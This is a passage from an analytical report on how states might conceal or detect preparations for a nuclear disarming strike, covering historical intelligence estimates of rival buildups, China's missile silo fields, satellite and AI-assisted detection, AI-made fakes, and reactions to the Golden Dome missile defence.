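Washington had kept quiet beforehand so that China would not learn what the United States knew, according to an Air Force official cited by SpaceNews. The public heard of the first two trials only after the third. An attacker may likewise not know which of its tests a rival has detected.

China described later tests of the same missile as missile defence. In a January 2010 test, it hit another missile at an altitude low enough to leave no lasting debris. According to a leaked State Department cable quoted by The Washington Times (2011), US warning satellites detected the launches of both missiles and their collision about 250 kilometres up.

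In May 2013 China launched a rocket and said the launch was a scientific experiment that released barium powder at an altitude of 10,000 kilometres. Nine days later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission noted press reports that US defence agencies considered it the first test of a new anti-satellite weapon. The Space Review's *Through a glass, darkly* (2014) checked the Chinese account using public information. A commercial satellite image from 3 April 2013 showed what looked like a missile truck on a new launch pad. People in Hong Kong photographed an exhaust plume much larger than a research rocket normally makes.

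The landing place was also revealing. US officials said that objects from the launch came down over the Indian Ocean. On the announced course, the Earth had to turn about 8,500 kilometres beneath the rocket for that to happen. The equator moves at about 1,670 kilometres an hour, so the flight must have lasted about

$$\frac{8{,}500}{1{,}670} \approx 5 \text{ hours}$$

A flight peaking at 10,000 kilometres would last two hours, and one peaking at 30,000 kilometres would last 6.7 hours. So the rocket must have climbed far above 10,000 kilometres, towards the orbits of many communications and warning satellites.

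The cover story left some doubt about the purpose of the launch but did not hide the launch. Other countries also test parts under other names. According to the Secure World Foundation (2025), US programmes for missile defence, inspection and satellite repair have tested technology that could attack satellites. Golden Dome's interceptors, due for flight tests in 2027, could attack satellites too.

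Most of this evidence concerns American sensors, which are probably the best in the world, so Russia and China might learn less from an American test.

### Trials at sea

Following a submarine is probably the easiest trial to keep secret. American crews often followed Soviet boats without the Soviet crews noticing, and a vehicle that only listens emits little that would reveal it. The risk of detection grows when vehicles follow in relays, because the submarine may hear their signals. The attacker could practise on its own submarines in home waters, but a Chinese fleet that practised on Chinese boats would learn little about following quieter American ones in the open ocean.

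The attacker would also have to test most of the fleet at once. A one-day search of a Russian or Chinese patrol area would take about 3,100 vehicles, and no navy yet has a fleet that large. A trial with 50 would show whether each vehicle could navigate and report a contact, but not whether thousands could share a few narrow communication channels or how many would break down on the same day. The full test would require support ships at sea, which satellites can photograph.

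The attacker can't test the last step, sinking a rival's submarine, on the real target, though it can fire a weapon at an old hull of its own.

### Rehearsing the parts together

In June 1982 the Soviet Union held the closest thing on record to a joint rehearsal. *Soviet Strides in Space* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1983) reports that Soviet forces launched two SS-11 missiles, a medium-range SS-20 and a submarine missile, and fired interceptors at two more long-range missiles. Meanwhile, an anti-satellite spacecraft passed close to its target about three hours after launch. During those three hours the Soviet Union also launched a navigation satellite and a photographic satellite, perhaps to practise replacing satellites lost in a war.

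The magazine published this account, by the space analyst Nicholas Johnson, nine months later. Johnson inferred the purpose partly from the timing, because the Soviet Union had never before launched another satellite during an anti-satellite test, and this time it launched two. There was no ordinary explanation for the coincidence, although there was one for each event by itself.

The exercise fired only a handful of missiles and did not practice the hardest task, finding submarines and mobile launchers. A full rehearsal would involve far more activity at once, and the rival might mistake it for an attack.

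Command exercises need much less equipment. Able Archer 83, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, was a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the decisions and messages for using nuclear weapons. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of manoeuvres. The Soviet Union was then developing RYAN, an intelligence programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its stations abroad to watch for signs such as changes in blood banks, shelters and evacuation plans for government leaders. It warned them that an attack might come under cover of an exercise.

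Historians disagree about how much Able Archer frightened Moscow. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the alarm was real. Eight days after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote that NATO's manoeuvres were getting harder to tell from preparations for an attack. General Viktor Yesin, who worked on the SS-20 force, recalled that his missiles went on combat alert. Western intelligence reported that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to the units that would use them. The CIA's leaders at first dismissed Soviet fears as propaganda, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), but a presidential advisory board took them seriously in 1990.

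The historian Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on East German and Czechoslovak archives. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance. Soviet officers monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario moved on to nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have kept its forces ready. RYAN was still largely a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence, and its list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986.

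Miles argues more convincingly that Moscow did not come close to attacking, and the National Security Archive also finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. The Soviet alert is harder to dismiss. Both sides cite Yesin, who said that Soviet commanders knew they were watching an exercise but could not completely rule out a strike. So a familiar exercise, which Moscow's spies and radio operators were following closely, still put some nuclear forces on alert. A rehearsal for a disarming strike could do the same, which would spoil a plan that relied on catching those forces in their bases.

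Familiarity can also help an attacker. Warsaw Pact officers stayed fairly calm partly because NATO held the exercise every year. A state could practise its attack orders annually until observers stopped worrying about the drills. The Soviet Union used exercises as cover when it sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

### What simulation could replace

AI could replace many trials of equipment when engineers already understand the physics involved. They can simulate an interceptor's final approach millions of times and save real shots for checking the model. AI could also pick out the few real trials that would reduce uncertainty the most. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on simulation and laboratory work to judge whether its warheads still work. But it checks those simulations against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and nobody has comparable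 data from disarming strikes.

Simulation is least reliable where success depends on the rival's secrets. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy gives the example of malware meant to disable a nuclear command network. Testing it on the real network could look like the start of an attack, so the attacker has to build a model of a system it knows little about. Winter-Levy also says a state that expects others to watch its missile tests could alter the tests to mislead the software learning from them.

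More computing power does not fix a wrong assumption. Suppose a simulation gives a strike a 99% chance of success, but there is a 10% chance that the attacker has misunderstood something that will make the strike fail. The overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, however many times the attacker runs the simulation.

### How much testing is enough

Real trials reduce that doubt, but each one may alert the rival. If every trial succeeds, the number needed to be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least $p$ is

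$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

The last column of the table uses an illustrative 2% chance that a rival would recognise any given trial as preparation for a disarming strike.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed, with no failures | Chance that the rival recognises none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 56% |
| 95% | 59 | 30% |
| 99% | 299 | 0.2% |

One failure would raise the number of trials needed from 59 to 93. The formula also treats trials as independent, but repeated trials against the same boat in the same waters reveal less than trials in varied conditions.

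An attacker facing ten submarines at sea would want something like the bottom row, since a 99% chance against each boat gives only a 90% chance of sinking all ten. If it could test its tracking on each boat once a month, 299 trials would take two and a half years. It could begin some of them while factories were still making vehicles, but could test the full fleet only after building it. Skipping those trials would shorten both the buildup and the rival's warning, but would give the attacker's leaders less reason to trust the plan.

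A state building in the open could accept having its tests seen, and successful interceptor tests might even help it pressure a rival. They would also let the rival's engineers measure the interceptor's speed and range and design faster missiles or better decoys. A state working in secret would more likely test the parts separately over several years, under ordinary names, and never rehearse the whole attack. Its rival would then have many small clues, collected by different agencies, and no single event that showed how they fitted together.

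## How well intelligence services have detected rival buildups

A government that collects many small clues still has to work out what its rival is building. It must notice that construction has begun, count what is there, forecast how large the force will become, and judge what it is for. Intelligence services have often done one of these tasks well and another badly in the same case.

### German air rearmament

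The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force, so Hitler's government built one in secret after taking power in January 1933. By the autumn of 1934 its growth was obvious, according to *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). That November Stanley Baldwin, then a senior minister, gave Parliament two estimates of German strength, the lower of which was 600 military aircraft. Germany actually had 584 that December.

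Baldwin's forecast was much worse. He expected Britain to have nearly 50% more aircraft in Europe than Germany a year later, provided Germany did not speed up. Germany adopted a larger programme in January 1935. In March Hitler falsely told British ministers that his air force had already caught up with theirs. Germany probably had fewer than 1,000 operational aircraft, while Britain had at least 3,000 including reserves. The British Air Staff correctly believed that the RAF was still stronger, but the Cabinet believed Hitler and wanted a faster expansion than the Air Staff did, so his claim sped up the British response.

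British planners then assumed that Germany would have 1,500 first-line aircraft by March 1937 and spend the next two years consolidating. By September 1939 it had 3,609, according to the official history, against 1,911 for the RAF at home and overseas. Historians still disagreed about the German total decades later. Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, counts 2,893 serviceable first-line combat aircraft and rejects a claim by Winston Churchill's biographer that there were at least 4,300. The total depends heavily on whether it includes aircraft that were unfit to fly at the time.

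By 1938 British officials were instead overestimating what the German air force could do. They feared that Germany would open a war with a knockout bombing campaign against London, although German air planners doubted that they could win an air war against Britain from bases in Germany. Wark (2010) argues in *The Ultimate Enemy* that faulty intelligence did much to shape the policy of appeasement.

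### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s American analysts made larger errors in the other direction, overestimating the Soviet bomber force. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 new heavy bombers, probably because some planes circled out of sight and flew past again. The next year, American analysts forecast about 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, but the Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200. U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, photographed far fewer bombers at its airfields than expected.

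Analysts then repeated the mistake with missiles. They noticed the Soviet programme early enough, and a U-2 photographed the main test site in August 1957, about two and a half years after construction began. In 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed many of the likely launch areas, they cut their estimate of launchers in service to between 10 and 25, still well above the true number of about four.

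Analysts filled the remaining gaps in their evidence with assumptions about industry. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces a forecast of 500 Soviet missiles a year to what American factories could have made. Analysts should have been more cautious, because Soviet factories had already produced far fewer bombers than a similar American effort would have.

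An AI-driven buildup could lead to the same error. Analysts who know what their own automated factories can make may assume that the rival's factories can make the same.

### Soviet missiles in the 1960s and 1970s

Satellites greatly improved counts of Soviet missile launchers. A missile silo usually took more than a year to build and was easy to see from above, so analysts could count the silos under construction and predict fairly well how many launchers would be ready in the next year or two. For later years, they had to guess how many silos the Soviet government would order.

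In 1964 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had about 1,300. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara said publicly in 1965 that he saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to build a strategic force as large as the American one. The United States had already decided on about 1,000 land-based missiles, and many officials expected the Soviets to settle for fewer.

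The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this underestimate famous in his 1974 article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* He collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missile launchers and bombers from the defence secretary's annual statements in the 1960s and early 1970s, and compared them with the numbers later deployed. The low end of the forecast range never exceeded the true number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high end reached it only nine times.

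An article in The New York Review of Books objected that Soviet forces had rarely exceeded the official worst case over the previous twenty years, and that experts had usually exaggerated the danger. The disagreement arises partly because the forecasts Wohlstetter examined start after the missile gap, and so leave out the largest overestimates. They also cover only the numbers of launchers and bombers, not warheads, accuracy or missile defences.

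The 51 forecasts are also far from independent, because one wrong assumption about when Soviet silo construction would stop could make the forecasts wrong in several annual statements in a row. Wohlstetter's figures are good evidence that American officials missed one very large expansion, but weak evidence that they usually underestimated Soviet forces.

In the 1970s the forecasts became too high again. The Soviet Union had begun putting several warheads on each missile and was adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. According to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some analysts expected these missiles to carry as many as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. The later total was about 6,400. Podvig concludes that the United States also seriously overestimated what the missiles could do, and that the window of vulnerability it feared never existed.

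### A weapons programme that looked like medicine

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and soon afterwards secretly expanded its work on them. Much of the new programme belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation set up in 1973–74 that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The whole effort eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

By the mid-1970s, American intelligence suspected that the Soviet Union was working illegally on biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned the real scale of the programme only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin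 admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Intelligence services took roughly two years to suspect the programme and sixteen to understand its size. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but photographs alone could not establish their purpose, because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons.

### China's silo fields

The most useful recent case is China's construction of about 320 missile silos in three deserts, because outsiders can follow much of it in commercial satellite images. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to date the decision on the size of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. Builders started work on the first field, near Yumen, in March 2020, so there were no silo fields to photograph for four or five years after the decision.

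A few clues had appeared earlier. The Pentagon wrote in its annual reports from 2018 to 2020 that China appeared to be considering silos for its new DF-41 missile. In September 2019 analysts described new silos at Jilantai, a missile training area in Inner Mongolia. Workers had put distinctive shelters over the excavations to protect them from the weather.

Decker Eveleth, then an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, recognised the same kind of shelter near Yumen in the first half of 2021. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains that he used pictures from Planet, whose small satellites photograph most places nearly every day at about three metres per pixel. A sharper satellite image covers only about 30 square miles, so an analyst would need more than 20 to cover the 700-square-mile site, and would have to know where to look.

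The inflatable domes over China's missile silo construction sites were still large enough to recognise in images with three-metre pixels. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* estimates that each dome covered 4,125 square metres, or about 460 pixels. The domes also stood about three kilometres apart in a regular grid. A commercial radar satellite took a picture of one of them in July.

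According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, the Federation of American Scientists soon found a similar field near Hami, and a US Air Force research institute found another at Hanggin Banner, now usually called Yulin. The construction dates and first counts below come mainly from Kristensen and Korda (2021).

| Field | Construction began | Made public | Delay | Silos counted in 2021 | Silos counted in 2026 |
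|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | 15 months | 120 | 120 |
| Hami | February or March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | 4–5 months | 110 | 110 |
| Yulin | April or May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | 3–4 months | about 40 | 90 |

Even the 15-month figure for Yumen overstates the delay in detection, because builders did the great majority of the work there after February 2021. The early count at Yulin was low because the field was still growing.

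These are the dates when the public found out. American intelligence may have known sooner, since defence officials had been warning for several years, without giving details, that China would at least double its stock of warheads. *Commercial satellites — not US intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg, 2021) points out that private analysts made the evidence public.

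### What is in the silos

Analysts found the silos but could not tell how many missiles China would put in them. Lewis leaned towards a "shell game", in which China would move a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to hit every silo. In the late 1970s the United States had planned to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in this way. Eveleth was neutral, and Kristensen and Korda questioned why China would need several fields for a shell game alone. Some people suggested that the sites were wind farms.

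China has barely acknowledged the silo fields. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025) calls it puzzling that a government would build something so easy to detect, perhaps to strengthen deterrence, and then deny it.

In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, about a third. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in satellite images from several companies. Korda (2026) suggests in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the loading may have happened between pictures, or that the Pentagon may have learned of it from spies or intercepted messages.

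The original images showed how many silos there were, but not that some may have been unable to launch a missile. In early 2024 the press reported an American intelligence finding that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids. That April and May, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably so that workers could repair or replace the lids.

Construction continued at all three fields as of 2026, and Kristensen and colleagues think the fields may be some years from full operation. Analysts keep finding new parts of the project. Tunnelling began at Yumen in early 2025. In May 2026, Torode, Chen and Kawoosa reported a large network of other military sites near the silos (*China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*).

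The silo project took about ten years from the decision in 2015–16 to the loading of the first third of the silos. The public learned of it roughly halfway through, which gave about four and a half years of warning before the Pentagon's report. Filling the silos with working missiles has taken much longer than digging them, so a rival had time to respond even after the fields were clearly visible.

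### How many warheads China will have

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads, up from about 290 in 2019. The Pentagon's figure is in the low 600s, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Kristensen and colleagues reach a total above 600 from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. If few silos are loaded, China has fewer warheads or is storing more for missiles it has yet to deploy. Kristensen (2026) thinks only about 34 warheads may be on missiles in peacetime, but calls that estimate very uncertain.

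Forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, forecast more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it forecast more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a number in the low 200s. That year the Pentagon expected the stockpile to at least double over the next ten years, but by its own estimate the stockpile passed 400 in about two years.

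The Pentagon now expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there from 620 in 2026, China would have to add about 95 a year, twice its average since 2019, and the Pentagon says production has recently slowed. But Korda considers the forecast increasingly plausible. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, though it would need more for a much larger force.

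The number of warheads depends on the type of missile as well as the number of silos. Lewis and Eveleth expected the silos to hold the DF-41, which may carry up to three warheads. The Pentagon now reports DF-31-class missiles there, which Kristensen and colleagues think carry one each. Filling all 320 silos would take 320 warheads with DF-31-class missiles and up to 960 with DF-41s, but the fields would look the same from above.

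### Delays and errors compared

The delays in the table run from the start of visible work or testing where possible, because the date of the original decision is often unknown.

| Case | Time until detection | Count at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| German air force, 1933–39 | Under two years | Nearly exact in 1934 | Too low |
| Soviet bombers, 1950s | About a year after the first flight | Too high | Far too high |
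| Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | About two and a half years for the main test site | Too high | Far too high |
| Soviet silos, 1960s | Usually months | Good | Too low |
| Soviet missile warheads, 1970s | Soon after flight tests began | Fairly good | Too high |
| Soviet biological weapons | Two years to suspicion, sixteen to the true scale | Far too low | Too low |
| Chinese silos, 2020s | 3 to 15 months in public | Good for silos, uncertain for missiles and warheads | Warhead forecasts too high before 2000, too low in 2020 |

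Intelligence services have usually detected large fixed structures within months to a few years. They have had more trouble counting weapons when they could not photograph most of the force, and their forecasts have sometimes been wrong even when the count was good. Baldwin knew how many aircraft Germany had, but his forecast was wrong because Germany later adopted a new programme.

The list also leaves out any buildup that nobody ever discovered, so the true average delay could be longer. Any missing cases are most likely programmes that governments abandoned early, since a large force is hard to keep secret for decades.

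A state that overestimates its rival may waste money or provoke an arms race, but it will probably respond in time. Underestimating the rival leaves it less time to respond. The United States underestimated the Soviet expansion of the 1960s without becoming open to a disarming strike, but the same error about a force of interceptors or submarine-hunting vehicles could be far more dangerous.

Faster construction would make forecasts harder still. In the 1960s analysts could see a year or two ahead because silos took that long to build. If robots finished a similar structure in three months, even a complete count of building sites would show only the next three months of growth. To see further ahead, analysts would need to watch the factories that made the robots and machine tools, and guess what those factories would make next.

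### What commercial images and AI add

During the missile gap, only a few governments could photograph a rival's territory from above. Now students and journalists can too, and they publish what they find. Kristensen and colleagues report that in November 2025 CNN used satellite images to show that Chinese missile-production and related sites had grown by 21 million square feet since early 2020. Floor area is a useful sign of industrial growth, but it doesn't show how many missiles a building produces. The finding also reached the public more than five years after the expansion began.

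AI helps most with searching. Suppose software checks all 9.6 million square kilometres of China in one-kilometre squares, finds 95% of the 320 silos and wrongly marks one square in 10,000. It would mark

$$0.95 \times 320 + \frac{9{,}600{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 304 + 960 = 1{,}264$$

squares. Only about a quarter would contain silos, but one analyst could look at all of them in a few days. The silos would also stand out because they form grids, whereas most false alarms would be scattered. Checking the same places again on another day would help less, since a wind turbine that fools the software once will probably fool it again.

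Tools for this kind of search are improving. In July 2025 Google DeepMind released AlphaEarth Foundations, an AI model that condenses each year's satellite data for every ten-metre square of land into a short list of numbers. Users can look for places that resemble a known site or have changed since the year before. One of the Chinese shelters would cover about 41 squares. Yearly summaries are too slow to give warning, since human analysts found the Hami and Yulin fields within five months. The same method could work with more frequent pictures.

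Governments are using AI too. In June 2025 the head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses images, said the agency had begun distributing some intelligence products that software made without human involvement. Language models can also process far more documents than analysts can read. They could search a collection like the two million procurement records that journalists gathered from Russia, and match an order for unusual sonar parts to a new building in a satellite image.

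These methods should shorten the time it takes to notice a buildup and make the count more accurate. They help much less in forecasting decisions that a rival's leaders have not yet made. There are also few past buildups to learn from, so a model trained on them could easily reproduce the assumptions that misled earlier analysts.

Some states have better access to satellite images than others. Many of the leading commercial satellite companies are American, and in March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to a government service that supplied commercial images. A state that feared an American buildup therefore could not count on buying images of it. China has its own large fleet of reconnaissance satellites, but smaller nuclear powers would have to depend on others.

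### What AI-made deception takes away

AI can also produce convincing fakes. In 2021 the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues used it to make false satellite images of Tacoma, Washington, with buildings in the style of other cities. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-made pictures of an Israeli F-35 fighter, supposedly shot down, spread widely online.

Forged satellite images are more likely to mislead the public than a government with its own satellites. To fool that government, the attacker would have to break into its image-processing system or change what its satellites photograph. Private analysts can compare images from different companies, as they did at Yumen with ordinary photographs and radar, and can look back through older images. Lewis and Eveleth first thought construction at Yumen had begun after February 2021, then found earlier construction in archived images.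 A forger would need to make years of images from several satellites consistent with one another.

Physical deception is older and probably more effective. In the 1980s China dug shallow false silos to protect its few real missiles, according to a 1992 study that Lewis and Eveleth quote. An attacker could use AI to design camouflage or decoys to fool the kind of software its rival is likely to use, and test them first on its own satellite images. It could also produce thousands of false procurement records and social media posts to hide a few true ones.

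Even with such help, hiding 300 silos or a new shipyard from daily satellite pictures would be very hard. But because fakes are easy to make, a government could have a reason to dismiss real evidence. Sceptics who argued in 2021 that the Chinese silos were wind turbines could by 2026 say that the pictures were computer-generated. A threatened government might then lose months persuading its allies that the pictures were real.

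## Telling preparations for a disarming strike from ordinary modernisation

Radar satellites, submarine hunters, accurate missiles and missile defences would all help in a disarming strike, but armed forces also want them for ordinary wars. A rival could count all of them correctly and still not know whether they were meant for such a strike.

| System | Ordinary military use | What that use would not explain |
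|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Following ships, tanks and conventional missile launchers | Near-continuous coverage of remote nuclear missile bases |
| Anti-submarine forces | Protecting shipping and a state's own missile submarines | Thousands of vehicles able to work in a rival's home waters |
| Accurate missiles | Destroying airfields and bunkers without nuclear weapons | Enough nuclear warheads to aim several at every silo |
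| Missile defences | Stopping a few missiles from a small nuclear state | Enough interceptors to stop what a large arsenal had left after a first strike |

Most of the suspicious signs depend on how many systems a country deploys and where, so they would appear late in the buildup. The first fifty satellites of a network for hunting nuclear launchers would look much like the first fifty of a network for hunting tanks.

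### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of this problem. The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if it has no wish to threaten them. Its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. If the weapons do look different, peaceful states get advance warning, because an aggressor has to acquire offensive weapons before it can attack. Jervis thought that acquiring them almost always takes a fair amount of time and is hard to disguise.

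Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of offensive and defensive. Defences that protect cities count as offensive, because a state is freer to attack if nobody can retaliate. Missile submarines count as defensive, because a navy would not use them to find other missile submarines. Jervis therefore thought a peaceful state could show its intentions by not building forces that hunt missile submarines.

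Jervis also saw why it might build them anyway. It would want to study how to hunt submarines in order to protect its own, and its navy might have to defend shipping against ordinary attack submarines. He thought the United States could defend shipping without endangering Soviet missile submarines, but only with difficulty.

In the safest nuclear world that Jervis described, both sides rely on missile submarines that neither can find. If submarine hunting became very effective, which Jervis considered unlikely, attack would have the advantage, but states would still get some warning from watching their rivals build the forces to do it. In the most dangerous world, attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive forces look alike. AI could push nuclear rivals towards that world if general-purpose satellites and drones became good enough to find nuclear forces.

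### Entangled forces

A conventional war could cause the same confusion much faster. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992), a study of the military competition in Europe in the 1980s, argues that ordinary land, sea and air operations can create pressure to use nuclear weapons. Such escalation requires neither an accident nor a leader who prefers nuclear war. For example, a navy hunting attack submarines might also sink missile submarines.

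In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton describes how conventional weapons are becoming more entangled with the systems states use to command nuclear forces and warn of nuclear attack. Ground radars would barely detect an American conventional glide weapon, for instance, so Russia would probably watch for it with early-warning satellites. The United States would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war, and Russia could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Acton called this danger "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018).

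A target that mixes its nuclear and conventional forces can make preparations for a disarming strike harder to tell from ordinary modernisation. In 2019 the Pentagon acknowledged that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could unintentionally damage its nuclear command system, according to the Luxembourg Forum's *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so satellites used to find conventional launchers would also find nuclear ones. An American official could honestly call such a network conventional even though it also put China's nuclear launchers at risk.

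### How much one new system should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much an ambiguous system reveals. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a rival is seeking a disarming capability, and the rival then builds a general-purpose radar constellation. They judge that it would do so with probability 0.9 if it wanted to disarm them and 0.6 if it did not. The revised chance is

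$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 7\%$$

Suppose the rival instead builds something with little other use, such as a large fleet of vehicles designed to follow missile submarines near their home ports. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, the result is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 57\%$$

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the constellation and 25 for the fleet. About eight independent signs as weak as the constellation would be as strong as the fleet alone. But real signs are rarely independent. A state preparing for a conventional war would want radar satellites, accurate missiles and better sonar all at once, so seeing all three is weaker evidence than multiplying their ratios would imply.

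The analysts' starting estimate also matters a great deal.

| Starting estimate | After the radar constellation | After the submarine-following fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 7% | 57% |
| 30% | 39% | 91% |

Two governments could therefore see the same satellites, reason correctly and still disagree. Chinese experts seem to start from a probability well above 5%. *Existential Need for Reducing US-China Nuclear Tensions*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, describes a long-held assumption in Beijing that Washington will never accept China's ability to retaliate.

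American statements have encouraged that view. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, points to American scholarly debates about gaining the ability to disarm a rival, and to the official emphasis on damage limitation, which means weakening a rival's retaliation to reduce the harm it does.

### The THAAD dispute

In July 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy a THAAD missile-defence battery in South Korea to protect it from North Korean missiles. The battery's interceptors could not reach Chinese missiles on their way to the United States. China worried more about the radar, which has a much longer range than the interceptors. In principle, it could track Chinese missiles early in flight and help other American defences tell warheads from decoys.

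The radar has a shorter-range mode for guiding its own interceptors and a longer-range mode for passing information to other defences. American officials said it would operate in the shorter-range mode, but China could not be sure it would stay in that mode.

According to *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative* (Van Oudenaren, 2025), China put prolonged economic pressure on South Korea over the American missile defence battery there, despite American assurances that it was only for use against North Korea. Chinese authorities stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China because the company had provided land for the battery. In October 2017 China and South Korea agreed to repair relations, and the battery stayed.

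By the arithmetic above, one battery should hardly have changed China's estimate, because the United States would probably have sent it even if it had been concerned only with North Korea. The United States already had two radars of the same type in Japan. China's strong reaction doesn't prove that its leaders feared a disarming strike, because putting pressure on South Korea did China fairly little harm and might have weakened South Korea's alliance with the United States.

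### Reactions to Golden Dome

China and Russia had better grounds for alarm about Golden Dome, since President Trump's original order of 27 January 2025 called for a defence against attacks by large powers. They condemned the project in a joint statement on 8 May, before Trump announced its design on 20 May.

In it they described a disarming strike, warning that the United States and its allies could use long-range weapons for a first strike and missile defences to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike" (as translated in CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*). They took a little over three months to say this publicly, but they had probably believed it for much longer, because Russian leaders had made similar complaints about earlier American defences.

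With few details of Golden Dome available, Chinese analysts writing in *World Affairs*, a magazine affiliated with the foreign ministry, speculated that it would include airborne lasers and an undersea surveillance system. The Russian analyst Aleksandr Ermakov was more cautious, suggesting that the Pentagon had probably not finished its plans, and that the system might be meant to defeat North Korean and Iranian attacks but only reduce the effect of a Russian or Chinese one.

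Many Chinese and Russian analysts also doubted that Golden Dome would work or that later presidents would pay for it, but these doubts did not necessarily reassure them. Van Oudenaren describes an article on a Chinese state-run website that argued a working system would undermine other countries' deterrents, while building one that didn't work would show American recklessness. Anyone who treats both outcomes as proof of hostility can learn nothing about American intentions from whether the system works.

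Golden Dome is harder to connect to what China and Russia have done. China's silo fields predate it, as do Russia's Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon nuclear torpedo. CSIS expects both countries to put more effort into existing programmes, and thinks China will see Golden Dome as proof that its earlier decision to build up was right. Asia Times reports that China is working on decoys, manoeuvrable warheads and hypersonic gliders to get past American defences.

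China has also been building defences. According to another article in Asia Times, it fielded a prototype missile shield before the United States had settled on a design for its own. The Chinese satellite that fired an interceptor in October 2026 could be part of the same effort, though its purpose is unclear. American analysts could reasonably have the same suspicions about these projects as Chinese analysts have about Golden Dome.

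Diplomacy in 2026 did little to reduce mistrust. In August, 41 states led by the United States called for 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches. Such notice would make some tests easier to interpret, but China called the appeal political theatre and Russia said it needed a detailed explanation, according to the Russian news report *«Политический спектакль»* (RuNews24, 2026).

General Guetlein narrowed Golden Dome's stated aim in September. Two months later, the South China Morning Post's *Атака на одного — атака на всех* (2026), an article available in Russian translation, still warned that the plans might only deepen mistrust.

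On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

### Waiting too long or responding too soon

A government with ambiguous evidence has to weigh the cost of a needless response against the cost of a late one. If a response would work, it is worth making once the probability of a real threat exceeds

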